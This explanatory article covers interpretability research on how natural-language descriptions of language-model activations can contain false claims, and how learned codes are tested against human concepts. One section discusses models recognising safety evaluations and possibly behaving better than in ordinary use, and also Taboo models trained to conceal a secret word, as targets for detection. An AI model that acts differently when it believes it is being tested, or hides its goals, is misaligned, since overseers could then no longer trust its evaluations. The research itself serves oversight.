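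The comparison probably makes the reconstructor look somewhat worse than it is. Denamganaï treated every original description as true, although these systems make many false claims. Some edits must have replaced one false claim with another, and the reconstructor could not be expected to favor either. However, the test could use the real activation, an advantage that a person reading the description would not have. The result also comes from only 35 conversations.

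Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from another version, for Qwen2.5-7B, and found that only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstruction depended much more on the general subject than on individual facts.

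### A warm start on false descriptions

If training favoured true descriptions, a verbaliser that began with false ones should stop producing them as it trains. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training two systems on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. One began with Claude's usual summaries. For the other, they asked Claude to write false statements related to each text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

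Both systems then went through the same reconstruction training. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and checked each claim against its text. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because nobody could tell whether it was true of the activation.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
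| Plausible claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final fraction of variance explained | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The system with the false start explained almost as much variance, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made its claims very slightly more plausible, but it removed almost two thirds of the normal system's plausible claims.

Training was much better at removing useless content. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reconstruction training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. They also asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries, for example through metaphors about merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. At the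 end, 2 in 1,000 did, including one that referred to Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for Carthage.

The difference makes sense because a sentence about Carthage that is the same for every activation uses up part of a limited description without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, while a false claim that changes with the text can help. When it does, nothing in training pushes the model to remove the claim.

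### Why the false descriptions worked

One possible explanation is that reconstruction relied mostly on a few correct details. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of a text correctly, even when the researchers asked for falsehoods, and the trained verbaliser often did the same. In earlier work, deleting the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs had little effect. The researchers also trained a system on final paragraphs alone, and it reached 0.67 in a shorter run.

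They also suggest that the false claims might vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn. For example, a claim about Portuguese fishing villages is wrong but still points to a traditional craft. Subtler patterns could also work, as in Dingeto's private codes.

Both explanations could be true. The evidence for correct final words is more direct, because the researchers tested final paragraphs separately but did not test for a code in the false claims. That evidence also suggests that the descriptions contained more true information than the 99.3% figure indicates, since a claim can include the correct last word and still count as implausible because it is wrong about that word.

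In a quick follow-up, one of the researchers started with a verbaliser trained to quote the last 64 tokens. It was bad at quoting, and the system at first explained only 0.19 of the variance, compared with 0.35 for a new baseline. After reconstruction training, both reached 0.67. The follow-up system made up passages in roughly the right style, often with the right last word. Very different descriptions can therefore get the same reconstruction score.

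The experiment used one small, fairly old model, 20,000 documents and a language model as the judge. Anthropic's version for the same model used 100,000 documents and explained 0.75 of the variance. Its version for Opus 4.6 explained only 0.61, but the claims were far more accurate. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the judges and the categories of claim differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Qwen results are a poor guide to how often larger systems make false claims. A false start on a model the size of Opus 4.6 would show whether a stronger reconstructor can also work from false descriptions.

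### Longer training and rewards for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed several versions of the autoencoder for another small model, Qwen3-8B, through 500 steps of reconstruction training. Scores on all their tests rose in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may contribute little to reconstruction, so training replaces it with information that contributes more.

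Quoting the text is one such alternative. In a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, the descriptions contained a run of 11.2 quoted tokens on average, compared with 2.8 in the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

Bazzani and Mossing also added a reward for claims that Claude judged to be true. When they used it for only the last 50 steps, the claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions less often revealed concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. One system described a text as an "indie music blog in Washington DC", while the one rewarded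 throughout training called the same text a "music listing involving release or artist context".

### No answer key for what a model "thinks"

All these counts cover false claims about the text the model read. Researchers can check whether a conversation mentions trademarks, but they can't look up what the model "thinks" about it, because an activation comes with no statement of what it means. Asking the model isn't enough, since its answer could be mistaken or dishonest, and different internal states can produce the same behaviour.

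An important example is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a safety test and might behave better than in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude's activations contained signs of such recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less common, or stayed equally rare, when they made the test prompts more realistic. The signs also increased or decreased as expected when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a direction they associated with being tested.

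These results make it likely that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. They add that the advice to confirm descriptions by other means works best for ordinary behaviour. With a hidden goal in a real model, there may be nothing to check the description against.

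Researchers can partly get around this by training a model to hide something they already know. Several groups have used "Taboo" models, which are trained to conceal a particular word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and gave the verbaliser the difference. Its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Training the verbaliser further on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't seen.

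Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that is present in a model's activations but missing from its answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. This suggests that the descriptions brought out information that Qwen couldn't easily express in its answers, though the verbaliser, itself a language model, may have made some of the inferences.

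Results on mathematics problems are less encouraging. Researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer school competition problems without writing out any working, then examined descriptions of the activation just before each answer. On the 123 easiest problems, 76% of the descriptions before correct answers at least hinted at how the model might have reached the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of reasoning. Of the descriptions before wrong answers, 14% contained at least a hint.

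The hints may also be guesses. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problems and some sample descriptions, and asked it to invent new ones without access to the activations. The reconstructor did as well with the best of ten invented descriptions as with the verbaliser's own. A verbaliser that recovers the problem from the activation could likewise invent a sensible route to the answer. Wrong answers are a better test, because the verbaliser would have to describe the particular mistake. Across the full set, only 2 of Gemma's 763 wrong answers came with a description that convincingly explained the error.

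## What each test can show, and why codes depart from human concepts

Researchers can check codes learned in the grid world against a complete list of its moves, but they have no equivalent list for a language model's activations. They have therefore tested codes in several ways, and a good result on one test can't substitute for a good result on another.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it can miss | Ground truth needed |
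|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | Codes that lose much of the input | Mixed primitives, changing meanings, rare features | None |
| Purity | Codes that each cover several labels | A separate code for every input | A label for each input |
| One-to-one matching | Primitives with no code of their own | Whether the model uses each code at the right time | The full list of primitives |
| Probe | Codes that lack the information | How the code arranges the information, and what else it records | Labels for one property |
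| Transfer to new inputs | Codes that store one particular result | Codes for composites such as "down-left" | Pairs made by the same hidden operation |
| Intervention on a code | Codes that have no effect | Other factors that the code also records | The correct effect |
| Agreement between runs | Codes that depend on the random start | Mistakes that every run makes | None |

The reconstruction score and agreement between runs are the only tests that need no ground truth, so they are the easiest to use on real data, but they are the least informative about primitives. The other tests are stronger when combined. On the grid, for example, the six-code alternative could also have produced good transfer, but the code–primitive table ruled out that alternative.

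### A purity of 100% with nothing found

Suppose that each of 100 inputs comes from one of four primitives, which we use as its label, and a model gives every input its own code. To calculate purity, as Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering* explains, we assign each code the most common label among its inputs, then count the share of inputs whose labels match. Each code here has only one input, so purity is 100%. But the model has only numbered the inputs, and purity would still be 100% if we had assigned the four labels at random.

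The problem appears when we measure the information in the code. Identifying one of four primitives takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and identifying one of 100 codes takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. So 2 of the code's 6.64 bits are about the primitive, a share of 0.30. The other 4.64 bits only distinguish the 25 inputs that share a primitive. The PNMI score from the speech experiments would be 2 / 2 = 1 and would not reveal the problem, because it divides by the uncertainty about the label instead of the information in the code.

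The table compares this code with two better ones.

| Score | One code per input | Two codes per primitive | One code per primitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Purity with shuffled labels | 100% | About 40% | About a third |
| Correct labels on new inputs | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the code's information that concerns the primitive | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1 |
| V-measure | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1 |
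| Inputs covered by a one-to-one match | 4% | About 50% | 100% |

Shuffling the labels gives a chance baseline, which shows how much of the score comes from the number of codes. A related check compares the learned codes with random codes from an untrained network. The random codes keep some of the structure of the inputs, so the comparison shows what training added. The chess model passed a check of this kind, since an SAE trained on a random network recovered far less information about the board.

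Held-out data tests whether the assignment of codes to labels works on inputs that were not used to make it. If a model gives every new input a new code, we can only guess the label, with a one in four chance of being right. The new inputs also have to differ enough from the original ones. If speakers read the same two sentences in both sets, a code tied to one place in a sentence could still pass the test.

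The remaining correction is to penalise extra codes. Rosenberg and Hirschberg's V-measure combines two requirements: each code should contain only one label, and each label should have only one code. Giving each input its own code scores 1 on the first and 0.30 on the second, with a harmonic mean of 0.46. The normalised mutual information in the Stanford NLP Group's chapter gives the same figure here.

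A score of 0.46 could look like moderate success, even though shuffling the labels would leave it unchanged. The penalty also lowers the score of a model with two codes for "left", although this is a mild fault for someone reading the codes. It makes sense to report the penalised score with purity and the chance baseline, because each measures something different.

### Probes and random answers

A probe can inflate a score in a similar way, because it is trained on labels and may learn much of the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, first trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these tags instead. Because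 the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising them.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. The neural network was 0.1 points better on the real tags, but it could also memorise nearly all the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

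*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one tag in the random task. The best possible model for that task is therefore a lookup table that stores each word's tag and assigns the most common tag to unknown words. This means selectivity mainly measures how easily a probe can memorise words, which is only one way a probe could learn the task itself instead of reading the property from the representation.

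Reconstruction makes the problem worse. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A code that allows perfect reconstruction should therefore pass every probing test in principle, however badly it mixes the primitives. In the four-object world, a probe that can combine two bits can recover colour perfectly from the code that stores shape and the XOR, while a linear probe gets at most three of the four objects right. Simple probes are more useful for studying how a code is organised, while powerful ones mainly show whether the code contains the information.

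### Interventions and repeated runs

Changing a code gives more direct evidence of what it does, but someone still has to decide which effect would be correct. Flipping the XOR bit in the four-object world has the same effect as flipping a colour bit, so the test also has to check what the bit's value means.

Intervention scores can also be unreliable. Besides the failures on synthetic data, Chanin found that the two deletion tests for SAEs gave lower scores as training on Gemma-2-2B went on, at least when they deleted 500 entries. Judged by these scores alone, a barely trained SAE would seem better than one trained for longer. Scores also vary with random choices within the test. When Chanin ran one of the tests five times on the same SAE, deleting 50 entries, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score.

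Measured agreement between runs depends heavily on what counts as a match. Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 5 million activations with one trained on 500 million. For 67% of the first SAE's features, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner in the second, but only 2% also passed the similarity threshold. A feature's closest partner can still be a poor match. In one pair from another SAE design, the feature learned from 5 million activations responded to words about diseases and medical research, while its partner, learned from 500 million, responded to mathematical expressions and code.

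Low agreement doesn't always mean that the features are noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose found only 30%, but they compared both encoders and decoders, while the 2026 study compared only decoders.

Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features mattered little individually, since deleting four times as many of them harmed reconstruction less than deleting stable ones did. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings (fragments of spelling) for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

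Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic features confined to a small region. The SAEs found the region but not the individual features, so an analyst could trust such a region without trusting any one feature in it.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features as both amounts grow, provided that training finds the best solution and every best solution has the same features. The second condition is identifiability. Without it, more data still removes sampling errors, but two runs can learn different dictionaries that are equally good. With it, if the best solution merges "animal" with "dog", every run will learn the same wrong feature.

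### From synthetic data to real data

In a synthetic test, the right answer is known because the experimenter builds the primitives into the data. A failure is fairly informative because the method has missed the kind of structure it was designed to find. A pass shows that the method works when the data follow the experimenter's assumptions about how many primitives there are, how they combine and how often they occur. Nobody knows whether those assumptions hold for real speech or activations.

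Small changes to a synthetic world can change whether a test appears to work. When Chanin varied the settings of the synthetic benchmark, the correlation between one deletion test and true recovery ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tried only the most favourable settings would have concluded that the test was excellent.

It is also hard to decide how many primitives there are. One-to-one matching needs a complete list, and even a purity score depends on how finely the data is labeled. A real process may have several equally good descriptions, for example with or without a separate vertical flip. The experimenters wrote one list for the image-editing world, but a photographer's archive has no such list. If two codebooks generate the same edits equally efficiently, there may be no answer to which one is true.

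Tests on real data can still support narrower conclusions. Researchers can show that a code fails to transfer, or that a feature vanishes when training starts from a different random seed, without knowing the true primitives. Positive results are harder to interpret. The best ones lead to a prediction that researchers can check by other means, as when descriptions of Claude's activations led them to faulty training data.

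### Why codes depart from human concepts

Some mismatches come from how the loss weighs changes. Squared error rewards a code for recording large changes in the data, such as a moving curtain or the difference between two kinds of "t", but people often care about tiny changes. The decimal point in a photograph of a bill covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out would barely increase the error. Using a different loss or reconstructing different features can help, as HuBERT's features did for speech codes.

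A code can also divide the world more coarsely or more finely than people do. "Down-left" is coarser than the moves on the grid, and six codes for one phoneme are finer than the phoneme. In Chanin's example, a language model might represent the letter L as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Combining the two easily recovers the human concept, but an analyst who expected a single feature would wrongly report that the model had no concept of L. Splitting a coarse code such as "down-left" is harder because it requires further information.

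When a code's meaning varies with context, as in the blue and green rooms, no single name fits it. Collecting more examples from one context makes a wrong name look more convincing. The analyst needs examples from several contexts, and the model must be designed or trained to use the code consistently across them.

Sometimes two vocabularies give the model the same loss. For example, a position on a map can be described by its distances north and east of the centre, or by its distance and direction from the centre. People prefer the first pair of numbers when reading a street grid and the second when reading a radar screen, but both allow perfect reconstruction. The unstable SAE features may be an example of this.

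The hardest mismatch to remove comes from human categories that depend on purposes absent from the data. A weed is a plant that someone doesn't want. The same dandelion can be a weed in a lawn and a crop in a field of salad greens, so reconstructing its leaves accurately won't determine which it is. Phonemes are partly like this because they depend on which differences in sound distinguish words. A model might infer which sounds count as the same phoneme if the recordings contain enough clues about words; otherwise, people have to supply that information.

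### A definition of alignment

Marconato, Passerini and Teso give the most complete account of what matching human concepts requires. In their account, hidden factors produce an observation, which a machine turns into a list of variables, M, and a person turns into a list of concepts, H. Neither list has to equal the hidden factors. A colour-blind person, for example, can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped produce an image. Interpretability depends on the relation between M and H, so it can vary from person to person.

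The imaginary knobs that a person turns while watching the machine's variables lead to a formal definition. A code is aligned if each variable meant for people can be written as

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Hᵢ is a single human concept, Nⱼ is random noise and μⱼ is a function that meets two conditions. The variable must stay the same when other concepts change and Hᵢ doesn't. And, on average over the noise, increasing Hᵢ must always increase Mⱼ or always decrease it.

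The second condition does separate work. Suppose a person turns a "size" knob through four settings:

| Size | Variable in code A | Variable in code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |

Neither variable responds to colour or shape, and a decoder can recover the size from either. But only code A is aligned. A person watching code B couldn't predict what value it would assign to size 5.

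The numbers in a codebook have no meaningful order, so this condition can't apply to them directly. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues use a looser definition that matches blocks of variables to blocks of concepts. Within a block, the code may mix variables as long as the mixing is reversible and a person can follow it. Switching between the two descriptions of a map position could qualify, but a block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky probably would not. Researchers need user studies to test whether people can follow a mapping. Leaving this important part of interpretability to experiment seems right, but it means nobody can verify alignment from the model alone.

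A further requirement applies when concepts influence each other. A person knows that heating a piece of metal can change its colour. A machine might have one variable aligned with temperature and another aligned with colour, but treat them as unconnected when it simulates a change. It would then wrongly predict that heating the metal has no effect on its colour. Marconato and colleagues therefore require that making a change in the person's concepts and translating the result into the machine's variables gives the same outcome as translating the change first and then making it in the machine's variables.

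They don't regard perfect alignment as enough for understanding, because a reader can still be inattentive or overwhelmed. It isn't strictly necessary either. People communicate well without agreeing exactly on what words mean, and someone who uses a model to sort ripe apples may need its concept of "red" to match their own, but not its concept of "blue".

Alignment is easier to measure when the concepts don't affect each other. In that case, a high score on a version of DCI that uses only linear predictors implies that both conditions for alignment hold. But a variable that rises with its concept along a curve instead of a straight line can score badly even though it is aligned. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the conditions separately, with interventions for the first and a rank correlation for the second. In 2023 they knew of no suitable measure for concepts that influence each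 other.

### What labels, interventions and feedback add

Labels supply the human distinctions that reconstruction lacks, but a code learned from labels can still record other things. Marconato and colleagues describe a test with pictures of simple white shapes. A model learns codes for shape and size from complete labels, with every object in the centre. The experimenters then move the objects towards one of two opposite corners and train a classifier to guess the corner from the shape and size codes alone. The classifier does better than chance, so information about position has leaked into the codes.

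They measure this leakage by how much the codes improve the best possible prediction of the corner. With two equally common corners, guessing without the codes has an average loss of 1 bit. If the codes let a classifier predict the corner with 75% confidence, and it is right 75% of the time, the loss falls to 0.81 bits, so the leakage is 0.19 bits. An accuracy score for shape and size would not reveal this leakage. They prove that aligned codes have no leakage, but alignment on centred objects doesn't guarantee alignment on objects near the edge.

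The labels must also come from the right people. Labels from crowd workers or language models are cheap, but they can leave out a specialist's concepts or combine several meanings under one name. The effort needed to match a code to a person's vocabulary depends on how well organised the code already is. For ten yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that a badly mixed code could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples, while an aligned code would take about ten interventions, one for each concept.

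Interventions on the world separate factors that always change together in recordings. For example, a washing-machine owner can change the temperature without changing the spin speed, which the preset programmes never do. Intervening helps to identify causes, but it doesn't show which causes people have names for.

Paired examples are a cheaper source of human information than full labels. Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Disentanglement*, use them to train a model with separate codebooks for colour, shape and size:

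1. The model receives two pictures and learns which category they share. For instance, a blue circle and a blue square share their colour.
2. It encodes both pictures and swaps their colour codes.
3. The decoder rebuilds both pictures from the swapped codes, and training reduces the ordinary reconstruction loss.

If the colour code also recorded the shape, the swap would spoil both reconstructions. The two blues can be different shades, so pairing them encourages the model to treat them as the same colour and use one code for a typical blue. Training on reconstruction alone would favour a separate code for each shade.

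People can then correct the codes. The model draws a typical example of each code, and a person who finds one that makes no sense can add a rule, such as "never use this code" or "use that code for these pictures". A spare code can later represent a new colour. Stammer and colleagues argue that people must keep revising the codes, because concepts are subjective and one task may need finer distinctions than another. This revision requires someone who already knows which categories matter and can recognise a mistake.

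### Codes that don't need to match

A code doesn't have to match human concepts to be useful. For compression or control, the quality of the result matters more than whether people can name each code. LAPA's codes helped a robot complete more tasks even though nobody showed that each one stood for a single command, and speech recognisers work well with thousands of sound states that no speaker could name.

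Requiring codes to match human concepts could also prevent discoveries. Stammer and colleagues note that learning concepts from raw data is most valuable where people don't know enough to define them in advance. Suppose a model had learned codes from blood tests when doctors spoke only of total cholesterol. A code that separated LDL from HDL would have scored badly on alignment with their vocabulary, but it would have predicted heart disease better than total cholesterol did. The sensible response would have been to adopt the distinction, which medicine eventually found by other means.

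People can learn a new distinction from a code only if the code keeps its meaning from one case to the next, so transfer and intervention tests still matter when no human label exists. Translating the code into familiar terms can produce an explanation that everyone understands but that misdescribes what the model computes, as the false claims in fluent descriptions of activations show. Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model. An auditor looking for a hidden motive may be safer relying on an unfamiliar code with a stable effect than on a familiar but inaccurate label.
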